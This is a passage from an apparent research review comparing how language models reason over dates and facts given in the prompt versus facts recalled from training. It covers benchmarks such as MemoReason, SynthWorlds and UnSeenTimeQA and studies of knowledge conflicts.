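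When the correct answer is "FC Aftermath", a model that answers "Barcelona" from memory gets no credit, so the scores of 32% to 46% in the last column must come almost entirely from reading the text. Uddin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was answering from memory instead of reasoning over the text, because these scores are close to the closed-book scores in the first column. That doesn't follow, and the similarity looks like a coincidence.

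The drop from the real article to the altered one is better evidence, but it probably overstates the familiarity effect. The researchers assumed that each article contained the answer. If some TempReason articles don't, GPT-4 could still answer those questions from memory when the names were real, but not after they were changed. The software also replaced only exact matches of a name, which can leave an article inconsistent, although the researchers checked by hand and found few such cases.

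### How MemoReason matches its two versions

Tighidet and colleagues started with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo program and Toyota. Most models have probably seen these articles in training. Each introduction has 12 questions, making 1,200 in total.

The 12 questions cover every combination of four question types and three answer types. Extractive questions ask for something the document states outright, while the other three types require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. The answer may change with the names and dates, as in the Velanthor question, stay the same in both versions, or be missing from the document, in which case the model should reply that it cannot be determined.

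They built the invented versions in three steps:

1. They marked every name, number and date in a document and gave each a type, so that a person replaces a person and a university replaces a university. Linked words change together, such as the name of a country and the word for its people.
2. They wrote rules that the replacements must obey. Dates have to stay in their original order, so no one can die before being born. New dates and numbers also have to fall within a limited range around the real ones, so that a historical figure doesn't live to 800. If a text gives the number of casualties and divides them into injured and dead, the new numbers must still add up.
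3. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed invented names, and the team checked that they did not appear on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. A program then picked numbers and dates that satisfied all the rules.

Doing this ten times for each document gave 12,000 invented question-and-answer pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote first drafts of the markings, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours. Almost half the question-and-answer pairs needed correction, which suggests that benchmarks built by software alone may contain many errors.

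The rules keep the order of events but not the time between them, so a 14-year interval for France can become an 11-year interval for Velanthor. A model that answers with the real interval it remembers will therefore get the invented question wrong.

### Results for questions about time

The table shows the scores of all nine models on the temporal questions whose answers change, 100 in the real version and 1,000 in the invented one. The scores are calculated from the drops and the number of wrong answers on the invented version, which the paper reports. A drop is significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

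| Model | Real | Invented | Drop | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 6.7 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.0 | 90.6 | 7.4 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.0 | 90.2 | 4.8 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.0 | 86.6 | 4.4 | yes |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.0 | 81.4 | 4.6 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.0 | 81.4 | 2.6 | no |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 82.0 | 66.4 | 15.6 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 72.9 | 4.1 | no |
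| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 47.0 | 43.3 | 3.7 | no |

All nine models did worse on the invented documents, and the drop was significant for five of them. The consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but the nine results aren't independent because every model answered the same questions. For a strong model, a small drop in score can be a large increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 2% of the questions wrong on the real documents and 8.7% on the invented ones.

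Over all 1,200 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. This drop is smaller because the total includes questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the document can't answer, where the models lost much less or improved. On temporal questions with unchanged answers, Claude lost 0.4 points, and only two models had significant drops.

Tighidet and colleagues describe the drops as a familiarity bias in reasoning, but a similar drop occurred on extractive questions, which need almost no reasoning. Averaged over the nine models, the drop was 6.0 points for temporal questions with changing answers, 5.5 for extractive questions, 4.9 for arithmetic and 10.8 for other inferences. Much of the drop on temporal questions may therefore come from trouble finding or copying unfamiliar facts rather than comparing dates. This comparison is only suggestive, because the question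 types differ in more than the reasoning they need.

Every model had the document when it answered, so the drops in performance do not compare reading with recall. If anything, they show that models use parametric and contextual knowledge together, since models read best when the text matched what they had learned.

Familiar content isn't necessarily the same as known facts. The real versions are Wikipedia introductions, so a model may have seen nearly the same sentences many times in training. Invented names such as "Molquesp" are also unusual strings of letters, which may be harder to keep track of whether or not the model knows the subject.

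### Names, dates and amount of reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues tested these replacements separately on three of the models, changing only the names or only the numbers and dates in the 400 questions with unchanged answers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and a statistically insignificant 1.7 when only the names did. Neither change alone had a significant effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think.

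Changing only the dates produces false statements about real people and places. A passage that keeps France and de Gaulle but dates the Fifth Republic to 1949 contradicts what the model learned, so Qwen's drop may come from this conflict rather than from a lack of familiarity.

The same problem arises when only some of the entities change. The researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of the entities at random and tested seven models. Accuracy fell until between 50% and 80% of the entities were new, then stopped falling or rose slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached its lowest score, 91.88%, with 80% replaced, and scored 92.30% when everything was invented. The researchers suggest that partly invented documents are hardest because the remaining real names lead models to recall facts that the text contradicts. That is plausible, but the rises were less than one point and may be noise.

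More reasoning raised scores without closing the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lets users choose how much reasoning it does before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

The gap was significant at all three levels but did not change significantly from one level to another. The two OLMo models are similar except that one has training in written reasoning. On all the reasoning questions, this model scored 15.0 points higher than the other on real documents and 12.6 points higher on invented ones. On the temporal questions above, it scored 35 points higher on real documents and 23 points higher on invented ones, so reasoning helped more when the content was familiar. The instructions may have exaggerated the difference between the models, because they asked for only a final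 answer and left the model without reasoning training no room to work anything out.

If the benefit came from memorized facts about the subject, it should be greatest for the subjects that training data mentions most. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data they could search, and found no clear relationship between how often a document's names appeared in that data and how much the model's score dropped. But all 100 subjects are famous, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

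### The shortcut test

The invented documents also test the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis, the idea that models recall stored answers instead of reasoning. An answer of "14" to the Velanthor question would support the hypothesis, but OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered "9", which is wrong for both countries.

Tighidet and colleagues measured how often wrong answers on the invented documents matched the real-world answer, which they call the shortcut rate. It ranged from 1.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Think to 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning questions, and from 0.4% to 3.9% on temporal questions alone. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

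These rates probably understate how often it happens. The paper's appendix defines each rate as an average over questions, counting a question the model never got wrong as zero, and the published numbers fit this formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 2.0% and gave 325 wrong answers to 3,000 invented reasoning questions. The real answer could account for anywhere from 2% to about 19% of those errors, depending on how they were spread over the questions. For the other eight models, the highest possible share is lower. Most wrong answers must still have come from something else, so the conclusion holds, but the published rates make it look more certain than it is.

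The test also doesn't show whether a model relies on the text when documents are real, because it uses only invented ones, which contain little that could prompt a memory. A model could work out the answer from the text when it reads about Velanthor but recall it when it reads about France, and the recalled answer would count as a correct reading of the text.

The researchers partly addressed this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The names could then prompt the model to recall an answer that was no longer correct. The shortcut rates for the four models they tested were still only 2.0% to 3.2%. These rates are the same kind of average, so they may also be too low, but they make it unlikely that models mostly recall answers whenever they see a familiar name.

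The results for individual questions are similar. When Claude answered a question about the real documents correctly, it got the invented version wrong 5.5% of the time. When it answered the invented version correctly, it got the real version wrong 2.1% of the time. Familiar content therefore helped more often than it hurt.

### SynthWorlds: an advantage that disappeared

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, made the same kind of comparison and got a different result. They took connected facts from Wikidata, renamed the people, places and organizations, and moved every date forward by 39 years. For example, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in 1935, became Yardley Raleth Quor, born in 1974, who receives one of his awards in 2043.

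GPT-5-mini wrote documents from the invented facts, and then a language model put the real names and dates back. This order kept GPT-5-mini from adding things it knew about the real subjects. To check whether the originals were recognizable, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that each invented page described something real, asked it to guess what, and deleted the pages it guessed correctly.

They then wrote 1,200 questions that combine facts from several documents, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. These are not mainly questions about time. Six models answered them in several settings, and the researchers scored the answers with F1:

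- **Closed-book.** Models scored about 20 on the real questions and close to 0 on the invented ones, as they should, since nobody can remember facts about an invented world.
- **One search before answering.** Scores rose in both worlds, but the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- **Searching and reasoning in turns.** Compared with the closed-book setting, the gap shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini.
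- **Ten documents, including all the ones needed.** The gap disappeared or reversed, so models did as well or better in the invented world.

A gap remained when models could search. Gu and colleagues attribute much of it to the search system, which found fewer of the needed documents in the invented world. The system uses a language model to index the documents and may work less well with unfamiliar names. When a model has to retrieve its evidence, familiar content can therefore help it find the evidence as well as use it.

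The result for the ten documents conflicts with MemoReason, where models did worse on invented text even though everything they needed was in the prompt. MemoReason's real documents come from Wikipedia. Those in SynthWorlds are newly written, so models can't have seen their sentences in training. If familiar wording accounts for some of the advantage of real text in MemoReason, that advantage would be missing from SynthWorlds. The questions and the models differ too, and neither study can separate these explanations. Gu and colleagues suggest that models did better in the invented world because their memories didn't interfere, but they didn't test this.

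A fixed shift of 39 years also keeps every interval the same, so a question about how long something lasted would have the same answer with the real dates and the shifted ones. MemoReason's dates are a stricter test of time reasoning because they change the intervals too.

In another SynthWorlds task, familiar content can help a model without supplying the answer. The model had to follow links from one page to another, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. On its way to the page for the Brussels area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and probably links to related pages, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When models could see only the links on real pages, GPT-5-mini used information it had not read in 48% of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. When they could also read the pages, these shares fell to 35% and 15%. A model reading a biography might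 use background knowledge in the same way, for example to tell a club from a national team.

### UnSeenTimeQA: scenarios with no real version

Uddin and colleagues avoided real people and places because they were worried about contamination. Answers to questions from existing benchmarks are on the web, and human reviewers limited to five web pages per question found between 88% and 98.8% of them. Writing questions about recent events helps only for a while. On questions from three benchmarks that collect new facts, a version of GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023 got two to nearly three times as many right as one with data up to September 2021.

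Their questions are about trucks and airplanes carrying packages between cities, a standard problem from a competition for planning software. A program produces a valid plan, such as loading a package, driving the truck and unloading it, and the researchers give each step a random duration. Templates turn the plan into English. There are ten scenarios with 25 to 33 events each, and the software can generate new ones whenever a model might have seen the old ones. Like the artificial networks in Test of Time, the scenarios contain no real-world facts for a model to recall.

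Every question is about where a package is at a given time. For example, if a truck carrying a package leaves one location at 10:34 PM and reaches the next at 11:13 PM, the correct answer for two hours before 12:36 AM is the truck. Other questions give the time directly or change the plan, for example by delaying a step by 42 minutes.

The difficulty depends on how much the text states about timing. Easy versions give the start and end of every event, and medium ones give the start and the duration. Hard versions give only durations, so the model has to add them up from the beginning. In some hard versions the events happen one after another, and in others they can overlap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the five models and for people, who answered 15 questions at each level.

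| | Easy | Medium | Hard, in sequence | Hard, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.9 | 63.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 92.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 84.4 |

These scores are raw accuracy with all the facts in the prompt, and they can't measure a familiarity effect because there is no real version of the scenarios to compare them with. GPT-4o scored over 90% on easy and medium scenarios about which it could remember nothing, which weakens Uddin and colleagues' conclusion that models depend on knowledge from training. It failed when the text left out start times, which made the questions harder but no less familiar.

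The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Their errors are more informative. The researchers read a sample of GPT-4o's wrong answers to the hard questions. When events happened in sequence, 60% of the errors came from leaving out an event. When events could overlap, 70% came from treating simultaneous events as consecutive, such as adding the loading times of two packages that were loaded onto the truck at the same time.

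## Facts learned in training compared with facts read in the prompt

MemoReason compares two kinds of text, not reading with recall. To compare reading and recall directly, researchers need the same facts in a model's weights and in a prompt. They can't easily find out what a commercial model learned in training, so many teach a model invented facts, check that it can repeat them, and then ask questions that need some reasoning. Unlike closed-book benchmark scores, the results mostly measure accuracy on facts the model knows.

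Most of the invented facts have nothing to do with time. Three sets of results concern time directly: comparisons of birth dates, closed-book questions with altered dates, and a study of how a year in the prompt changes what a model recalls. The rest show how models use stored facts in general, and dated facts may behave differently.

### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. The researchers asked questions in both directions, such as what Hawthorne is known for and who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In a separate test, they put the sentence in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it.

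| Order in the sentence | Learned, question in the same order | Learned, question in reverse | In the prompt, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

When the question was reversed, the fine-tuned model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. The gap between the last two columns is the largest possible, but the prompt test was much easier. The prompt contained the one relevant sentence and three worked examples, while the fine-tuned model had to recall one of 90 facts.

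The same problem seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it could name their celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text on the internet rarely mentions the parent first, but they can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's training data.

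Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse depends on how it was trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained partly to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions.

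### The same documents, learned or read

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented documents or put the same documents in the prompt, then checked which of several possible answers the model rated most likely. None of the documents concerned time.

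The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse* correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but almost none when it had learned them in training. It also did much better on syllogisms when the facts were in the prompt, such as working out how "troff" relate to "yomp" given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon.

The advantage was moderate on 2,200 short articles about a made-up hierarchy of animals and objects. It almost vanished for categories when the articles said only which larger category they belonged to. The prompt held only about an eighth of the articles, because the model got worse as the prompt grew. The two conditions therefore weren't quite equal, although many facts appeared in more than one article.

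Two other results limit the conclusion. A smaller version of the model did worse on tasks such as syllogisms when it read the documents than when it had learned them. The full-size model's score with the documents in the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. This resembles the familiarity effect and means that reading has less of an advantage when the text is unfamiliar.

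Fine-tuning also matched reading the documents in the prompt, and often did better, when the researchers had a model write inferences from the documents and added them to the training text. But the added text can contain the conclusions being tested, so the fine-tuned model may have recalled a conclusion instead of drawing it.

Fine-tuning only roughly approximates how models learn about famous people. Messi's transfer to Paris appears in the training data thousands of times, in many wordings and with the facts in different orders, which should make it easier for a model to use than a fact learned from a few invented sentences.

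### Comparing stored dates without writing them down

The clearest evidence about stored dates comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Small models were trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with five differently worded versions for each person. The models could then give nearly everyone's birth date.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others. In one version, the model answered straight away, and in the other it first wrote down the facts it needed, such as "October; September", before answering yes or no. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people.

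| Question | Guessing | Answer only, 10,000 | Facts first, 10,000 | Answer only, 50,000 | Facts first, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was she born in a later month than someone else? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Is her degree subject "luckier" than someone else's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 88.8 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

(The "luckiness" of the 100 subjects is an arbitrary ranking that the models had to learn.) The 12 months form only 144 ordered pairs. A model that could easily retrieve a stored month should not need tens of thousands of examples to learn to compare two of them.

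Some models that could give a person's full birth date struggled to give the birth year alone. The biographies write dates as "October 2, 1996", and Allen-Zhu and Li think a model has to produce the month and day before it can reach the year. If so, this would matter for questions that depend only on years.

Larger models had similar trouble. GPT-4 gave real people's birth dates correctly about 99% of the time. But when it had to say which of two people was born first without writing out the dates, it got 71.1% right for people born from 1900 to 1950, and 52.3% for those born from 1900 to 1910. Writing the dates first fixed the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the lower score for the earliest decade to a smaller amount of training text, but birth dates within a single decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

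Here the model has learned the facts but fails to reason about time with them. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test the same questions with the biographies in the prompt. The closest result they report is that GPT-4 can determine whether the sum of two small numbers in a question is even without writing down the sum.

Written steps partly test the claim that models reason less reliably over facts in context than over facts recalled from their weights. Once the model has written "October; September", it can read the months as if they had been in the prompt. Its comparisons were more accurate when it could read the facts than when it had to use them straight from its weights. This is evidence against the claim, at least for short, clean facts that the model has just written itself.

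### Why one stored fact is hard to use to find another

The usual explanation for these failures is the way models compute. Most language models are transformers, which process the text in one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token they write. To answer "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" with just a name, a model has to find the year 1989 in its weights and use it to find Margaret Thatcher before it writes the first token of her name.

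If the model writes "1989" first, it starts recalling the second fact on a new forward pass, with the year already in the text. If both facts are in the prompt, the model still has to connect them, but it doesn't need to recall either from its weights.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested how a model combines two learned facts in a single pass, a task they call composition. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on a random network of facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many of the conclusions that follow from combining two of those facts. They then tested it on conclusions it hadn't seen.

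After about 14,000 training steps, the model correctly reproduced over 99% of its training data, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the new conclusions right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This late jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

They then looked at what had changed inside. They ran the model on a question, replaced one of its internal states with the state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. They also translated internal states into the words they most resembled. Early on, the model seemed to have memorized each conclusion separately. After grokking, it worked in two stages:

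1. The lower layers find the first fact, so that by the fifth layer the model's internal state represents the linking entity, Michelle.
2. The upper layers use Michelle to find the second fact, 1964.

To combine two facts learned in training, a model needs the second fact to be available in its upper layers as well as its lower ones. Nothing in training pushes the model to store a copy there unless the fact has served as the second step of some conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested a model on questions that combined facts it had seen only individually, and it answered none correctly, even after two million training steps.

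The result was different on a second task, comparison. The model learned attributes of 1,000 invented entities, such as their ages, and had to identify the younger of two or determine that they were the same age. After grokking, it retrieved both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, so it could also compare entities whose ages it had learned but never seen used in a comparison.

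These tasks are similar to questions about time, but not the same. Asking which of two people was born first is like comparison, and asking who was in office when something happened is like composition. This suggests that the second kind of question should be harder to answer from memory without written steps. But the evidence for the mechanism comes from a tiny model with artificial facts, and a large model may answer such questions in other ways.

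### A small model that beat two large ones

The same paper contains the best-known evidence in favour of facts in the weights. Wang and colleagues made the comparison task much harder by replacing some entities' ages with comparisons to other entities. For example, if Ann is younger than Carl, who is 30, and Bob is older than Dana, who is 40, then Ann must be younger than Bob, although neither of their ages is given.

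Carl and Dana are hard to find because each entity in a question appears in more than 50 facts on average, and each linking entity in more than 900. The researchers trained the small transformer on all these facts until it grokked. They also turned the facts into sentences and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time. Gemini got either all the facts about an attribute, 28,200 on average, or a selection of about 5,400 that was enough to work out the answer. GPT-4 Turbo got only the selection because the full set didn't fit in its prompt.

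| Model | Facts | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Selection in the prompt | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All in the prompt | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selection in the prompt | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Small transformer | Learned in training | 99.3 | |

Guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini did badly with a chain of thought partly because it often concluded that the facts couldn't settle the question (70.7% of the time with all the facts in the prompt). Even when the large models reached the right answer with a chain of thought, most of the reasoning they wrote was wrong.

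The result is striking but narrow, because the models differed in much more than where the facts were. The small transformer was trained for a very long time on this one set of facts, including many solved comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini were given everything once. The researchers did not test the large models after training them on the facts, or a small model that reads the facts in its prompt after similar practice.

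The length of the prompt may also explain a lot. GPT-4 Turbo did badly on the largest networks in Test of Time, and the selection here had nearly nine times as many facts as those networks. Few real questions about time need thousands of facts, so a failure with 5,400 facts is weak evidence about how a model would handle a five-line list of football clubs.

Wang and colleagues found that the small transformer had worked out most of the missing ages for itself during its long training. When it got a question, it had much less searching left to do and could compare two values. A model can therefore do some of the reasoning during training, whereas a model that reads the facts in the prompt has to do all of it when it answers. A model might similarly combine many scattered articles about a famous person's career into one consistent timeline during training. But this experiment doesn't test that,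 and the composition task shows that even very long training doesn't guarantee that a model can combine any two facts it knows.

### How written reasoning helps a model recall

Written steps help models recall individual facts as well as combine them. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions were simple ones that need just one fact, and the prompt contained no supporting text. The study reports raw accuracy, but the same model answers in both modes, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap between them.

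One study sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the chance that at least one was right. Reasoning raised that chance for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So the models knew facts that they almost never produced without reasoning.

To find out why, the researchers first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on a single try from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Repeating the sentence worked better than including it once, so the extra computation seems to help by itself. On the first set, however, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy again.

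In one example, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning contained no useful facts. Long filler text also produced the correct year, but a single "Let me think." did not.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts that the model had written while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For instance, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

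Wrong facts that a model recalls while reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. When all the checked facts in its reasoning were correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.4% of the answers right on the first set of questions, against 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap exists because hard questions lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers. Comparing different attempts at the same question, which accounts for difficulty, gave a smaller gap that still favoured correct facts.

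*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with versions trained to reason, using closed-book questions such as what a given medical code means. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that succeed. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54.1% of the medical questions correctly, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, answered 77.8% correctly.

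Prompting the models to work down through the code system, from chapter to code group to individual code, narrowed the gap. DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 to 79.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had evidently learned many of the codes in training but couldn't recall them directly.

These pairs of models differ in more than one stage of training, so the researchers ran a more controlled test with Qwen3-8B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions about rare facts that it couldn't answer, then tested it on questions about different facts that appear often in training text but that it had also failed to answer. Its score rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same rare facts. The model still couldn't produce about 90% of the facts, either because they were harder to recall or because it had never learned them despite their frequency.

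Neither paper tests whether the same approach works for questions about time, where a model might list a footballer's clubs and dates before picking one. Step-by-step prompting didn't help GPT-4 on CoTempQA's closed-book questions, but GPT-4 hadn't had the kind of reasoning training that the newer models have.

### Questions about time answered from memory

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, recall dated facts. They asked closed-book questions and then reworded them. On the main set of 3,000 questions about news from 1987 to 2007, the models got only 26% to 43% right in the original wording. These raw scores include many questions whose answers the models didn't know. The table shows how many of the correct answers the models lost when the wording changed. The last row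 uses a different set of questions, based on Wikidata.

| Change | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A relative date replaces the year | "in 1954" becomes "69 years ago" | 28% to 50% |
| The year disappears | "What prize did Hemingway win?" | 40% to 49% |
| The question asks for the year | from which award Yoichiro Nambu got in 2008 to when he got the Nobel Prize | 47% to 68% |

When a question uses a relative date, the model has to work out the year and then use it to find the fact. All six models could work out which year it was five years ago, so the arithmetic alone probably wasn't the problem. The single-pass explanation would predict this difficulty, though the evidence here is indirect.

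The losses probably overstate the harm from rewording. Wallat and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in both versions. If a model's answers vary slightly at random between wordings, some correct answers will always disappear, and the count leaves out questions that the model gets right only in the new wording.

More than half of the correct answers were still correct without the year in the question. Some of those questions have only one possible answer whatever the year, and for others the model may have given the most common answer. A correct closed-book answer to a question that includes a date is therefore weak evidence that the model used the date.

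The models were fairly good at giving the year of an event but had trouble saying which of two events came first. This looks similar to GPT-4's difficulty with birth dates, but these models may not have known the dates they needed, since some pairs came from the same year and the models were much worse at exact days than at years.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, examined the internals of four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see how a year changes the answer. They took sentences from TempLAMA and replaced only the year. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, and changing the year to 2020 makes it Juventus.

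The study kept only subjects for which the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers. A model can't pass this filter by always naming a player's best-known club, and missing knowledge can't explain the results either.

The researchers found two ways the year affects the answer. One is that the year changes how the model represents the person. They took the internal state at the last token of the person's name from a prompt with one year and put it into the same prompt with another year. This made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's less likely, and hardly affected the answers for other years. A general signal for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year seems to pick out a part of that particular person's history.

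In the second route, the model reads the year directly at the end of the sentence, just before it answers. Transferring only this signal between prompts restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. The signal became a preference for one answer almost entirely in the upper layers.

The effects of the two routes roughly add up, and models use both for most questions. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

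The study shows that these models use the year when they recall such facts, and that they can do so in a single pass without writing out intermediate steps. But they may not be comparing 2020 with the dates when Ronaldo joined and left Juventus, because a learned link between "Ronaldo in 2020" and Juventus could produce the same results.

The findings might also explain a small effect in Wallat and colleagues' tests. All six models did better when the year came at the start of the question instead of the end, with relative gains of 0.6% to 4.8%. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so the year can affect how it represents a name only if the year comes first. Niwa and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this explanation because they always put the year first, since moving it while keeping the answer at the end makes for odd English sentences.

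## Experiments in which the context contradicts what the model learned

Niwa and colleagues changed the year in a prompt to see which stored fact a model would recall, but their prompts never contradicted what the model had learned. Other researchers deliberately create such contradictions, called knowledge conflicts, and record whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory.

### Why dated facts cause conflicts

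A model's training data ends on some date, called its knowledge cutoff. A passage written after that date can contradict what the model learned and be right, because the world has changed. A passage can also be old, and the model may have learned something newer. Both can happen in retrieval, where search systems often return passages from the wrong year.

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. The latest US president in that data is Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021. Donald Trump was president for the four years before that and again from January 2025. The prompt contains a news report about an order that "President Trump" signed.

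| Question | Date of the report | Right answer | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was president in June 2018? | 2018 | Trump | memory and report |
| Who was president in June 2023? | 2018 or 2025 | Biden | memory |
| Who is president? (asked in October 2024) | 2018 | Biden | memory |
| Who is president? (asked in October 2025) | 2025 | Trump | report |

A model that always copied the name from the report would get both Biden questions wrong, and one that always relied on memory would get the October 2025 question wrong.

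The report and the model's memory are each true of their own time, so they don't strictly contradict each other. They seem to conflict when a date is missing. To resolve the conflict, a model needs the date the question is about, the date the report was written and the date its own training data ended.

### Following a source and reasoning over it

These experiments measure whether a model's answer agrees with the context or with what the model learned in training, not how well it reasons over either source. Suppose the prompt wrongly lists Biden's term as 2017 to 2021, and the question is who was president in 2018. A model that answers "Biden" has compared the dates correctly but relied on a false list. A model that answers "Trump" may have rejected the list because it conflicted with what the model learned in training, or it may never have used the list.

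When the prompt contradicts what a model learned, sound reasoning can lead to an answer based on either one, and the experimenter decides which answer counts as correct. Studies differ in this choice, so a high score can mean following the prompt in one study and ignoring it in another.

### Whether models consider how changeable a fact is

A model could resolve some conflicts by considering whether a fact is likely to change. A baseball player can change teams but not birthplaces, so a passage that gives him a new team is more believable than one that gives him a new birthplace. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models use this difference.

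WikiRecentChanges is a dataset built from a copy of Wikidata dated 3 December 2025. It has about 2,400 stable facts, such as birthplaces and native languages, and about as many that changed during 2025, such as sports teams and positions held. For each fact, a language model wrote one short paragraph with the true answer and another with a plausible false one. For example, Adriane Lopes is the mayor of Campo Grande in Brazil, but in the false paragraph she became governor of the state on 1 January 2025.

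Two of the four combinations test whether a model considers how changeable a fact is. It should reject a false paragraph about a stable fact and accept a true paragraph about one that has changed. Knowing that a fact can change doesn't help the model reject the false paragraph about Lopes, because mayors sometimes become governors.

The prompt told the models to evaluate the paragraph critically and not to rely on it by default. The table shows how often six reasoning models gave the paragraph's answer.

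| Model | False paragraph, stable fact | False paragraph, changed fact | True paragraph, changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 |
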